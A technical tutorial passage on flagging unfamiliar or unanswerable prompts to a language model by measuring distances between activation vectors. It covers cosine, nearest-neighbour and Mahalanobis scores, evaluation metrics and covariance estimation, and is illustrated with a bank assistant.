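# Distance scores on language model activations for flagging unfamiliar and unanswerable prompts

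## What the detector is meant to catch

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike those a system's builders prepared it for. A large language model turns every prompt into vectors, which are lists of several thousand numbers, and similar prompts tend to get vectors that lie close together. To use a distance detector, an operator collects a reference set of ordinary prompts, stores their vectors, and measures how far each new prompt's vector lies from them. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system abstains, either by declining to answer or by handing the prompt to a person or another system. The method's main appeal is that it needs no examples of bad prompts, since nobody can list in advance everything that users will type.

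### Five prompts for one bank

Suppose a bank runs an assistant that handles ten kinds of request, including interest rates, PIN changes, bill payments and fraud reports. It cannot move money between accounts or freeze an account. *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) uses this division to test detectors, with ten banking categories inside the assistant's scope and five outside it. Five customers now write in.

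| Prompt | Does it resemble the reference set? | Is there a correct answer? | What the bank wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the interest rate on my savings account?" | Yes | Yes | An answer |
| "How many miles is it from San Diego to Las Vegas?" | No, it comes from another domain | Yes, and the model probably knows it | A polite refusal |
| "Move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking" | Partly: it is about banking, but the reference set has no transfers | It is a command, and the assistant cannot carry it out | A handover to staff |
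| "What is the savings rate at your Atlantis branch?" | Yes, in its wording | No, the branch does not exist | A correction |
| "What was your savings rate in March 1987?" | Yes, in its wording | Yes, but the model does not know it | An admission, or a search of the archive |

The transfer request and the Las Vegas question (lightly reworded) come from CLINC150, a collection of 23,700 short queries that Larson, Mahendran and colleagues assembled for this purpose in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019). Of these, 22,500 fall into 150 categories, and the other 1,200 are out-of-scope queries that fit none of them. Larson and colleagues argue that out-of-scope queries are inevitable because most users do not know what an assistant can do, and that a system that misses them may perform the wrong action. Their best classifier sorted more than 96% of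 the in-scope queries correctly, but no system they tried caught more than 66% of the out-of-scope ones.

The Las Vegas question is a far unfamiliar prompt because it comes from another domain. The transfer request is a near one because it comes from the right domain but its category is missing. Near prompts are much harder to catch. When Zhang and colleagues gave RoBERTa, a text model from 2019, five training examples per banking category, it flagged 97.0% of the far prompts and 78.4% of the near ones. They used the classifier's confidence rather than a distance, but the difficulty is not specific to one score. To test whether shared keywords were the cause, they masked the words that the confused categories had in common, and most of the confusion remained.

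The Atlantis question is worded like an ordinary query about rates. *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (Du, 2026) builds pairs of prompts in the same way, changing one element and keeping the rest, so that "currency of Japan" becomes "currency of Atlantis". A distance score can flag the altered prompt only if the false premise moves its vector away from the reference set. In Du's tests, this happened for undefined mathematics but not reliably for factual questions. Questions can also be unanswerable without a false premise. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also includes underspecified, subjective and outdated questions. For example, "is it too late to cancel?" looks routine but can't be answered if the customer doesn't name the payment.

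The danger with the 1987 question is hallucination, a fluent but invented figure. Whether the question resembles familiar ones has little bearing on that danger. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 scores as predictors of hallucination across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Mahalanobis distance, the best-known distance score, ranked among the worst five in 10 of them. The paper measured the distance of responses, not prompts, so the result bears only indirectly on the bank's problem. Its tentative explanation is that an invented answer comes from the same model as a true one and need not look atypical. That explanation applies reasonably well to prompts too, since a question about an obscure rate need not look atypical either.

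A prompt can also be unfamiliar even when the model knows the answer. Almost any current model can give the distance to Las Vegas, for example, but the bank may not want its assistant to do so. Unfamiliar prompts are not always out of scope, either. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) separates shifts that introduce new categories from shifts of domain or style that leave the categories unchanged. If a customer reports a fraud in German, or in verse, the form is unfamiliar but the request is one the assistant is meant to handle. A distance score may well flag it, and the bank would then turn away someone it could have served.

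### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the vectors of the layer below. These vectors are the model's hidden states, or activations. In the notation of *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), $h_{m,\ell}(x,t)$ is the hidden state of model $m$ at layer $\ell$ for prompt $x$ and token position $t$. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so a 12-token prompt produces 12 × 32 = 384 hidden states, or about 1.6 million numbers.

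A detector has to reduce a prompt's activations to something it can compare, usually one vector per prompt. In a decoder-only model, the design used by Llama and most current chatbots, each token's vector draws only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt, and *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) uses that one. Older text models such as BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, whose vectors draw on the text in both directions and have 768 numbers each in the standard sizes. With these models, researchers often use the vector of a special token at the start to represent the sentence. Averaging the vectors of all tokens is another option, but it has a known weakness. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives a toy case in which familiar and unfamiliar sequences differ token by token but have indistinguishable averages.

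The layer matters too, because what it means for two prompts to be near each other changes from layer to layer. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) follows 2,256 factual questions through four models. In the early layers, the vectors for questions with twelve different countries as their answers are mixed together. At a single later layer, the share of questions whose vector lies nearest the average for their own answer jumps. Those averages are based on the answers the model gave, not the correct ones, so a wrongly answered question can lie well inside a cluster. This is another reason not to expect distance to flag the 1987 prompt.

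Activation vectors can distinguish two kinds of input only if the network has learned to encode the difference. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so the two sets of vectors overlapped heavily, and Mahalanobis distance did barely better than guessing. They argue that a distance score measures whether an input's features lie far from the training features, while the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. A language model trained to predict all kinds of text has reason to encode far more distinctions than a three-class image network, so the failure should be less drastic there, but it should still occur, most likely on near prompts.

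### Who decides what is familiar

For an image classifier, the natural reference set is the training set. But Xu and Ding (2024) note in *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the usual division into training and test data may no longer apply when people use a pretrained language model without extensive further training.

A bank that downloads an open model normally gets the weights without the pretraining text, so it cannot compute that text's vectors. Even with that text, the score would measure little more than whether a prompt looks like ordinary writing. A general pretraining corpus includes travel guides, banking manuals and retellings of the Atlantis myth, so all five prompts would be close enough to it to get through.

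In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) define in-distribution data relative to the dataset of interest for the task, not the pretraining data. By this definition, a prompt is familiar if it resembles what the deployer put in the reference set, whether or not the pretraining data contained similar text.

By choosing the reference set, the deployer has considerable control over what an alarm means. *Trust The Typical* (2026) uses a sample of acceptable prompts, so toxic, adversarial and off-topic prompts all count as outsiders. Du uses prompts with known answers. The calculations are similar, but an alarm suggests misuse in the first case and a question without an answer in the second.

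It also leaves room for the deployer to make mistakes. If the bank fills its reference set from raw chat logs and customers often ask for transfers, transfer requests will count as familiar even if the assistant can't make transfers. Sorting prompts by hand is difficult too. When Larson and colleagues used writing tasks designed to elicit out-of-scope queries, only about 69% of the results were out of scope. The finished collection still contained errors. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) found a request for today's weather forecast among the out-of-scope queries, although the collection has a weather category.

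### AUROC and FPR95, worked by hand

Nearly every test of these detectors uses two numbers, both calculated from prompts whose class the tester already knows. Here are ten such prompts for the bank, with invented distance scores.

| Score | Prompt | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Interest rate on savings | Familiar |
| 12 | Change my PIN | Familiar |
| 15 | Pay the water bill | Familiar |
| 16 | Order new checks | Familiar |
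| 17 | Move 100 dollars to checking | Unfamiliar (near) |
| 26 | Freeze my account | Unfamiliar (near) |
| 30 | A long, angry report of a fraud | Familiar |
| 34 | Miles to Las Vegas | Unfamiliar (far) |
| 41 | A joke about politicians | Unfamiliar (far) |
| 50 | Is three-day-old rice safe to eat? | Unfamiliar (far) |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random unfamiliar prompt scores higher than a random familiar one. Five prompts of each kind make 25 pairs. The three far prompts score higher than all five familiar ones, giving 15 pairs in which the unfamiliar prompt scores higher. The transfer and the account freeze each score higher than every familiar prompt except the fraud report, giving another 8. The AUROC is 23/25 = 0.92. A tied pair would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Li and colleagues report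 0.537 for the dog pictures.

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of unfamiliar prompts accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. Four of the five familiar prompts is only 80%, so the threshold has to rise to 30 to accept the fifth, the fraud report. At 30 it also accepts two of the five unfamiliar prompts, the transfer and the freeze, so FPR95 is 40%.

A single prompt causes all of this error. If the angry customer had written more briefly and scored 14, AUROC would be 1 and FPR95 would be zero. That would change AUROC by only 0.08 but FPR95 by forty percentage points, because FPR95 depends on the few oddest prompts in the familiar class. An operator who has promised to turn away no more than one ordinary customer in twenty needs FPR95, but it is unstable on a small test set.

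Some papers swap the classes, setting the threshold to flag 95% of the unfamiliar prompts and then counting the familiar ones flagged by mistake. In the example, the threshold drops to 17, the fraud report is the only false alarm, and the error is 20% instead of 40%. Podolskiy and colleagues report both versions for a simple word-count classifier on CLINC150. The error is 43.9% when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar queries and 31.7% under the swapped convention, so this difference alone can make a comparison across papers misleading. Setting the threshold on familiar prompts makes more sense for a deployer, who has plenty of them but seldom has a fair sample of unfamiliar ones.

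### From image classifiers to decoder-only models

Distance scores came to language from computer vision. An image classifier must pick one of its classes, and its output probability can be high even for a picture that belongs to none of them. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) instead used the network's inner vectors to score each image by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, a distance that allows for how much the training images vary in each direction. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images (CIFAR-100), their detector caught 90.9% of the pictures from another dataset, LSUN, against 45.6% for the best earlier method. In a breakdown on another pair of datasets, plain Mahalanobis distance caught only 54.5%, against 86.6% for the earlier method. It reached 96.4% only after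 they added a small perturbation to each image and combined the scores of several layers. Podolskiy and colleagues applied the score to text encoders, which they first fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled requests. On CLINC150, RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.984, against 0.971 for the same model's confidence. The requests it missed were often close to a familiar category, such as "read my friend's text message", which is close to the category for sending text messages.

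Fine-tuning was unnecessary for detecting far prompts, and even harmful. Uppaal and colleagues used RoBERTa without fine-tuning, with newsgroup posts as the reference set, and tested it on sentence pairs from a logical-inference dataset. FPR95 was 0%, against 24.8% for the best fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning did help when the reference set and the test prompts came from different categories of news, raising the Mahalanobis AUROC from 0.550 to 0.877. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) had already taken Mahalanobis distances from every layer of a pretrained encoder, without category labels, and fed them to a one-class classifier, so Uppaal and colleagues slightly overstate their novelty when they describe their work as the first to apply distance detection directly to a pretrained language model. According to *AP-OOD*, Ren and colleagues then extended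 the approach in 2023 to encoder-decoder models, which read a text with one half and write with the other. Decoder-only models were a less obvious candidate, because their training specialises the hidden states for predicting the next token, and such a vector may not also summarise the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested the LLaMA family, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and found that without fine-tuning every size caught far prompts almost perfectly, but only the largest did well on near ones.

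## From a prompt to a distance score

For this, Liu and colleagues needed only a frozen model, one whose weights stay as they are, and a formula applied to its activations. The bank could copy the procedure in six steps:

1. Choose the reference prompts.
2. Put every prompt into the same template.
3. Run the frozen model on it.
4. Keep one vector, either the last token's or the mean over tokens.
5. For a cosine score, subtract a fixed mean vector.
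6. Compute the score, a single number that rises with distance.

The reference prompts go through steps 2 to 5 once, and the bank stores the result. Each new prompt then goes through steps 2 to 6.

### Choosing the reference prompts

The reference set should contain the requests the bank wants to answer, in every form customers use. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, combined a safety classifier with a distance score that used safe conversations as its reference set. When they translated other safe conversations into Swahili, the combination flagged 98.4% of them. After they added 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set, the share fell to 7.6%, while average recall on harmful conversations stayed at 44.8%. A bank that turns away customers who write in German could try adding a few dozen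 German prompts. It should read them first, because 20 unwanted prompts could make the detector let similar prompts through.

The number of prompts needed depends on the score. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on a few examples from each of several banking categories and computed the scores from equally few. With one example per category, cosine distance reached an AUROC of 0.905 on the missing categories, while Mahalanobis distance reached 0.5, which is no better than guessing. With ten per category, cosine distance reached 0.968 and Mahalanobis distance 0.937. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) used a much larger reference set of 10,000 news articles for a summarisation model.

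The bank also needs ordinary prompts outside the reference set to choose a threshold. Customers ask the same things repeatedly, so a random split would put near copies on both sides, and the held-back prompts would look closer to the reference set than genuinely new ones will. *The Shape of Wisdom* avoids this problem by splitting its data by subject instead of by question, so all questions about one person or town stay on the same side. The bank could split its prompts by customer.

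### From text to vector

Liu and colleagues wrap each sentence in a fixed template, with one heading before the input and another where the output should begin. The last token is then the same for every prompt, so any difference between last-token vectors must come from the text before it. Without a template, adding a question mark would change which token the detector reads. The template also includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer puts before each user's message. If the bank rewrites its system prompt, it has to run all the reference prompts again.

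When averaging activations over tokens, it makes sense to include only the customer's tokens. With 300 tokens of instructions and a 12-token question, the question would otherwise make up less than 4% of the average. Numerical precision also matters a little. With movie-review sentences as the reference set, Liu and colleagues measured a Mahalanobis AUROC of 0.991 at full precision, 0.990 at 16 bits and 0.955 at 8 bits.

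No layer or pooling rule is best in every case. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Natural Language Understanding via Implicit Layer Ensemble* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2022) found that neither BERT's last layer nor a combination of scores from all layers was reliably best. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (Colombo, Gomes and colleagues, 2022) averages the vectors of all layers before scoring, while *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) averages the tokens of the second-to-last layer. Du found the widest gap between answerable and unanswerable mathematics in layers 2 to 5. Feng and colleagues' combined detector had an average recall of 44.8% with the last token and 39.3% with the mean over tokens when the vectors came from their fine-tuned safety classifier, whose training had concentrated on the last token. With vectors from the original pretrained model, the two were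 practically equal (39.4% and 39.3%). The last token of a late layer is a reasonable place to start. Searching for a better layer requires examples of unfamiliar prompts, and the method is meant to work without them.

### Cosine distance and the shared offset

Let $z$ be the new prompt's vector, $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the reference vectors, and $\mu$ their mean, or centroid. The cosine distance to the centroid is

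$$d_{\cos}(z) = 1 - \frac{z \cdot \mu}{\|z\|\,\|\mu\|}.$$

Cosine distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. It ignores the vectors' lengths, so it misses any prompt whose vector is unusual only in length.

It also assumes that familiar prompts all point in roughly one direction, which can be badly wrong. When Podolskiy and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on CLINC150, the centroids of the 150 categories ended up nearly at right angles to one another and nearly equal in length. With centroids like these, a prompt at the exact centre of its category has a cosine distance of $1 - 1/\sqrt{150} \approx 0.92$ from the overall mean. A prompt at right angles to every category has a distance of 1, which leaves a gap of only about 0.08 in which to set a threshold. An operator who has category labels can instead keep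 one centroid per category and take the smallest distance.

Frozen models often have the opposite problem, because all their vectors share a large common component. Researchers call this anisotropy and measure it as the mean cosine over all pairs of different texts:

$$\text{anisotropy} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(z_i, z_j).$$

Liu and colleagues, who take the absolute value of this mean, measured 0.47 for LLaMA-7B and 0.999 for RoBERTa on CLINC150.

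For example, suppose two questions about savings have the vectors (10, 2) and (10, 1), and a question about Las Vegas has the vector (10, −3). The cosine between the two savings questions is 0.995. The Las Vegas question has cosines of 0.883 and 0.924 with them, even though its second coordinate has the opposite sign. The anisotropy is 0.934. If the shared first coordinate were 100 instead of 10, every pair would have a cosine above 0.998.

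The mean of the three vectors is (10, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 2), (0, 1) and (0, −3). Now the savings questions have a cosine of 1 with each other and −1 with the Las Vegas question. Before the subtraction, the shared 10 obscured these differences because it dominated every dot product and every length.

Subtracting the reference mean and then measuring cosine distance to that same mean gives an undefined score, because the subtraction turns the mean into the zero vector, which has no direction. Subtracting the reference mean works when prompts are compared with individual reference prompts or with several category centroids. With a single centroid, the subtracted mean must come from a broader collection.

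Du avoids the problem by subtracting the mean of all the prompts in an experiment, including the unanswerable ones, and then measuring distance to the centroid of the answerable prompts. A live system doesn't have future prompts, so it would have to fix the mean beforehand. Du also warns that distances computed with different means are not comparable.

Angles also need careful reading after centring. Du reports a cosine of about −0.84 between the centroids of mathematical and factual prompts and calls this near-orthogonality, but the angle is about 147 degrees, which is closer to opposite than to orthogonal. Centring itself causes some of this opposition. It makes the overall mean zero, so the group centroids, weighted by group size, must add up to zero and can't all point the same way.

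### Distance to the nearest reference prompts

Instead of summarising the reference set by its mean, a detector can keep every vector. Cho and colleagues find the reference prompt with the highest cosine similarity to the new one and use that similarity as the score:

$$s(z) = \max_i \cos(z, z_i).$$

A low $s(z)$ means the prompt is unfamiliar, so $1 - s(z)$ serves as a distance. The score does not require the reference set to have any particular overall shape. The bank's ten kinds of request can lie anywhere, and an unusual request counts as familiar if the bank contains a similar one.

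One close neighbour is enough to make this score low, so a single transfer request left in the reference set by mistake gives every similar transfer request a low distance. The score also misses near prompts that resemble a legitimate one. For example, "move 100 dollars to my checking" may resemble "pay 100 dollars on my water bill".

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use the $k$-th closest vector instead. They scale every vector to length 1, sort the reference vectors by Euclidean (straight-line) distance from the new one, and take

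$$r_k(z) = \| z - z_{(k)} \|,$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th in the sorted list. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so with $k = 1$ this ranks prompts exactly as Cho and colleagues' score does. It suffers from a shared offset in the same way, and any centring has to come before the scaling.

A larger $k$ makes the score less sensitive to stray examples in the reference set. With $k = 10$, one misplaced transfer request no longer matters. But a larger $k$ also raises the scores of prompts from small categories. If the reference set holds only 20 fraud reports and $k$ is 50, a typical fraud report's fiftieth neighbour is in another category, so the report gets a high score. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for a collection of 50,000 images in ten categories.

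The nearest-neighbour method was proposed as an alternative to Mahalanobis distance that needs no assumption about the data's distribution. On an ordinary image classifier, its average FPR95 over five unfamiliar datasets was 29.2%, against 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance. However, Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five, including pictures of house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%), and much worse on the other two, including photographs of places (83.5% against 47.8%). An operator can't know in advance which sort of unfamiliar input will turn up, so these results only modestly favour nearest neighbours.

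### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much the reference vectors vary in each direction. With one mean, it is

$$M(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the reference vectors. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, rewrite the square in a more readable form. Choose axes along which the reference vectors vary without correlation (the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$). If $l_j$ is the distance of $z$ from the mean along axis $j$, and $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the reference vectors along it, then

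$$M(z)^2 = \sum_j \frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

Each term is the square of the number of standard deviations between the prompt and the mean. Many papers leave out the square root, which changes the scores but not their ranking.

Suppose a two-dimensional reference set has mean (10, 0), variances of 4 and 0.25, and no covariance, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. Suppose also that the first coordinate mostly reflects a message's length and the second its topic, although coordinates in a real model are unlikely to be this easy to interpret.

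| Point | Euclidean distance to the mean | Mahalanobis distance | Cosine distance to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (14, 0), a long message | 4 | 4/2 = 2 | 0 |
| B = (10, 2), an odd topic | 2 | 2/0.5 = 4 | 0.019 |
| C = (20, 0), a very long message | 10 | 10/2 = 5 | 0 |

Euclidean distance puts B nearest because it gives a unit of length and a unit of topic equal weight. Mahalanobis distance puts B farther out than A because familiar messages vary a lot in length and hardly at all in topic. Cosine distance flags only B. A and C lie on the line from the origin through the mean, so they differ from the mean only in length, which cosine distance doesn't measure, and even C goes undetected.

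If the reference vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, the Mahalanobis distance measures how improbable a vector is. Half the squared distance, plus a constant, equals the negative logarithm of the probability density. In two dimensions, about one familiar prompt in 7 would lie at least as far out as A, one in 3,000 at least as far as B, and one in 270,000 at least as far as C.

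*Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) defends the Gaussian assumption as the default because, for a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the greatest entropy and so adds the fewest further assumptions. It also acknowledges that embeddings sometimes deviate from a Gaussian. Sun and colleagues ran a normality test on their image vectors, and every category failed. The distance can still be computed when the assumption is false, but the probabilities above no longer apply.

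The formula may also help explain why 20 Swahili conversations made such a difference. Suppose 20 of 2,000 reference prompts are in Swahili and lie far out along an axis of their own. They raise the variance along that axis so much that it contributes at most 99 (2,000/20 − 1) to the squared distance of another Swahili prompt at the same position, no matter how far out that position is.

A single mean fails when the familiar prompts form separate clusters. If two categories have centres at −5 and +5 along some axis, each with variance 1, the overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 26. A prompt at 0, where there are hardly any familiar prompts, gets the lowest possible score. Lee and colleagues' original method avoids this by computing a mean $\mu_c$ for each category $c$ and taking the smallest distance:

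$$M_{\text{class}}(z) = \min_c \sqrt{(z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes the variation around the category means, and all categories share it. The prompt at 0 now has a distance of 5 from both centres. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the idea to linear discriminant analysis, an older classification method that models each category as a Gaussian. The bank needs category labels and has to assume that every category varies in the same way. If fraud reports are more varied than PIN changes, the detector will be too strict with fraud reports and too lenient with PIN changes. Podolskiy and colleagues saw little difference between one mean and many on their fine-tuned models, and the single mean was more robust when they reduced the training data. Both did far better than Euclidean distance.

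The choice of categories can also change which prompts count as familiar. *AdaptiveGuard* uses two categories, safe and unsafe, and measures a prompt's distance to the nearer one. Known types of attack therefore count as familiar, and the safety classifier has to catch them. The distance score is meant to flag new types.

Neither version detects ambiguity. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which presents a library of methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty, notes that scores of this family can't detect ambiguous inputs from a familiar domain. For example, "Is it too late to cancel?" could be close to the mean and still have no answer.

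### What a background corpus cancels

The two-dimensional example makes Mahalanobis distance look more sensitive than it is. In 4,096 dimensions, each axis adds 1 on average to a familiar prompt's squared distance, so the total is about 4,096 and the distance about 64. This is consistent with the typical distances of 50 to 100 that Feng and colleagues report for their models. If familiar prompts are Gaussian, their squared distances have a standard deviation of about 90. If a prompt is five standard deviations out along one axis, as C is, and ordinary along the others, that axis adds only 25 to its squared distance. The AUROC for such prompts would be about 0.58, barely better than guessing.

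Ren and colleagues' 2021 paper documents this dilution in an image model. Images from unfamiliar but similar categories stood out along the 120 axes with the largest variance. Along the remaining axes, familiar and unfamiliar images had similar distances, and those axes contributed so much to the sum that they drowned the signal. Their remedy was relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the squared distance to a second, background distribution:

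$$\text{RMD}(z) = M_{\text{ref}}(z)^2 - M_{0}(z)^2.$$

Here $M_{\text{ref}}$ is the distance to the reference set and $M_0$ the distance to the background, each with its own mean and covariance matrix.

Suppose general text has the same mean as the bank's prompts and the same variance of 4 in length, but its variance in topic is also 4.

| Point | Squared distance to the reference set | Squared distance to the background | Relative score |
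|---|---|---|---|
| A, a long message | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B, an odd topic | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| C, a very long message | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The background cancels the variation that the bank's prompts share with text in general. For example, length varies in both, so it doesn't affect the score, which depends on topic alone. Cancelling thousands of such shared axes removes most of the noise.

The drawback is that C looks no more suspicious than A by this score, even though it is extreme by any standard. Other inputs that are equally strange for the bank and for general text, such as a page of random characters, can go unflagged for the same reason. An operator who worries about such inputs should keep the plain distance as a second check.

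The two papers by Ren and colleagues use different backgrounds. The 2021 version used the reference set itself with the category labels removed, and its first term was the distance to the nearest category. That version needs at least two categories, because with only one the two terms are identical and the score is always zero. The 2022 version used a broad outside corpus and no labels. For summarisation, the background was 10,000 examples from C4, a large collection of English web pages. The bank would need to run the background texts through the same template and model as its own prompts.

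Ren and colleagues read a negative relative score as a sign that the input belongs to the reference domain and a positive one as a sign that it doesn't. Zero is only a rough dividing line because the subtraction doesn't account for each distribution's spread. In the example above, an input is equally likely under both distributions at a score of about 2.8, so it is safer to set the threshold using held-out prompts.

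The correction helps most with frozen models and near prompts. On CLINC150's out-of-scope queries, it raised the AUROC of a frozen BERT from 0.755 to 0.920. After fine-tuning, the plain distance scored 0.979 and the relative distance 0.976. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning had removed most of the uninformative variation. Podolskiy and colleagues' results also suggest that fine-tuning changes which axes separate unfamiliar queries from familiar ones. In their fine-tuned RoBERTa, the unfamiliar queries stood out along the low-variance axes after the first 150, and the frozen model showed no such pattern.

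For the summarisation model, whose reference articles came from the BBC, the plain distance had an AUROC of 0.651 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and the relative distance raised it to 0.828. On Reddit stories, which are much less like news, the plain distance already reached 0.974. A logistic classifier trained to separate BBC articles from C4 pages scored higher on CNN and the Daily Mail, with an AUROC of 0.997. However, it gave near and far texts much the same scores, whereas the relative distance placed news from other publishers between the BBC and Reddit.

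Both distances clearly failed on sentences from legal documents given to an English–French translation model, with an AUROC of 0.511 for the plain distance and 0.389 for the relative one. A value below 0.5 means that the legal sentences generally scored as more familiar than held-out sentences from the training domain. Ren and colleagues found that the legal set shared more of its individual words with the training data than any other test set did, which may be the reason. Replacing the background corpus with sentences from C4 made little difference to their translation results overall.

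### Storage and cost per query

The table gives approximate figures for vectors of 4,096 numbers, 10,000 reference prompts and ten categories. The relative score is the 2022 version.

| Score | Numbers stored | Multiplications per query |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance to one centroid | 4,096 | 8,000 |
| Maximum cosine similarity to any reference prompt | 41 million | 41 million |
| $k$-th nearest-neighbour distance | 41 million | 41 million |
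| Mahalanobis distance, one mean | 17 million | 17 million |
| Mahalanobis distance, ten means | 17 million | 17 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 34 million | 34 million |

Storage for nearest-neighbour scores grows with the number of reference prompts, while storage for Mahalanobis scores grows with the square of the number of coordinates in each vector. The two methods take up the same space when there are as many reference prompts as coordinates, here 4,096. For very large reference sets, Sun and colleagues point to approximate search methods that take milliseconds even with billions of stored vectors.

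The amount of computation should not decide which score to use. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 8 billion multiplications for each token it reads, and even the most demanding score in the table adds only about half a percent to the computation for one token. *LM-Polygraph* likewise rates Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis distance as low in both computation and memory, and lists the need for access to training data as their drawback. Colombo and colleagues object that inverting the covariance matrix can be prohibitive in high dimensions, because the work grows with the cube of the vector's length. For 4,096 coordinates, the inversion takes about 69 billion operations, roughly as many as the model needs to read nine tokens, and is done only once. Their more serious objection is that the matrix can be ill-conditioned when data are scarce, so that small errors in the estimate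 become large errors in its inverse.

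## Estimating a covariance matrix in thousands of dimensions

Data for estimating the covariance matrix used in Mahalanobis distance are usually scarce. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, the matrix has 8,390,656 distinct entries (4,096 variances and 8,386,560 covariances), but a reference set of 500 prompts provides only about two million numbers from which to estimate them.

### Fewer prompts than dimensions

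After the detector subtracts their mean, the 500 reference vectors add up to zero, so any 499 of them determine the last. They therefore span at most 499 directions, and the estimated covariance matrix has rank at most 499. The estimated variance is zero in at least 3,597 directions, so the Mahalanobis formula, which divides by the variance along each axis, is undefined.

Software usually gets round this with a pseudo-inverse or a ridge term. The pseudo-inverse leaves out every axis with zero variance. The ridge adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to every variance, so an axis with zero variance gets the weight $1/\varepsilon$:

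$$M_{+}(z)^2 = \sum_{\lambda_j > 0} \frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j}, \qquad M_{\varepsilon}(z)^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j + \varepsilon}.$$

As before, $l_j$ is the prompt's distance from the mean along axis $j$ and $\lambda_j$ is the estimated variance. Suppose ordinary prompts are Gaussian with a true variance of 1 in every direction, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. The average squared distances are then:

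| Prompt | Pseudo-inverse | Ridge of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 500 reference prompts | 499 | 499 |
| A new ordinary prompt | about 70 | about 3.6 million |

With the pseudo-inverse, a new ordinary prompt scores far lower than any reference prompt, because about 88% of its squared deviation lies in directions outside the span of the reference set, which get zero weight. With the small ridge, those directions contribute more than 99.9% of the score. The pseudo-inverse therefore ranks prompts only by their deviation inside the span, and gives an ordinary score to a prompt that is unusual only outside it. The small ridge ranks prompts almost entirely by their distance outside the span, so unusual deviation inside it has little effect on the score.

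Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, had this problem with activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. One of their scores was a ratio of two Gaussian likelihoods, and they had too few prompts for the number of dimensions. For that score, they projected everything onto the directions in which their trusted prompts varied, as a pseudo-inverse does, so an anomaly outside those directions could not affect the score.

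Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) tested the effect of the covariance estimate on text in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, which produces 768-dimensional vectors, on five examples per category from ROSTD, a collection of requests to a digital assistant. With a covariance matrix computed from those 60 examples, the AUROC for out-of-domain requests was 0.85. Computing the matrix from about 30,000 training requests, without changing the model, raised the AUROC to 0.99, so most of the error had come from the covariance estimate rather than the vectors.

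Most of the gain came with the first 400 requests. A covariance matrix estimated from 400 vectors in 768 dimensions is singular, so a detector can rank prompts well without an invertible matrix. This is probably because fine-tuning had concentrated the variation in relatively few directions. A frozen model may need more prompts.

### Slightly more prompts than dimensions

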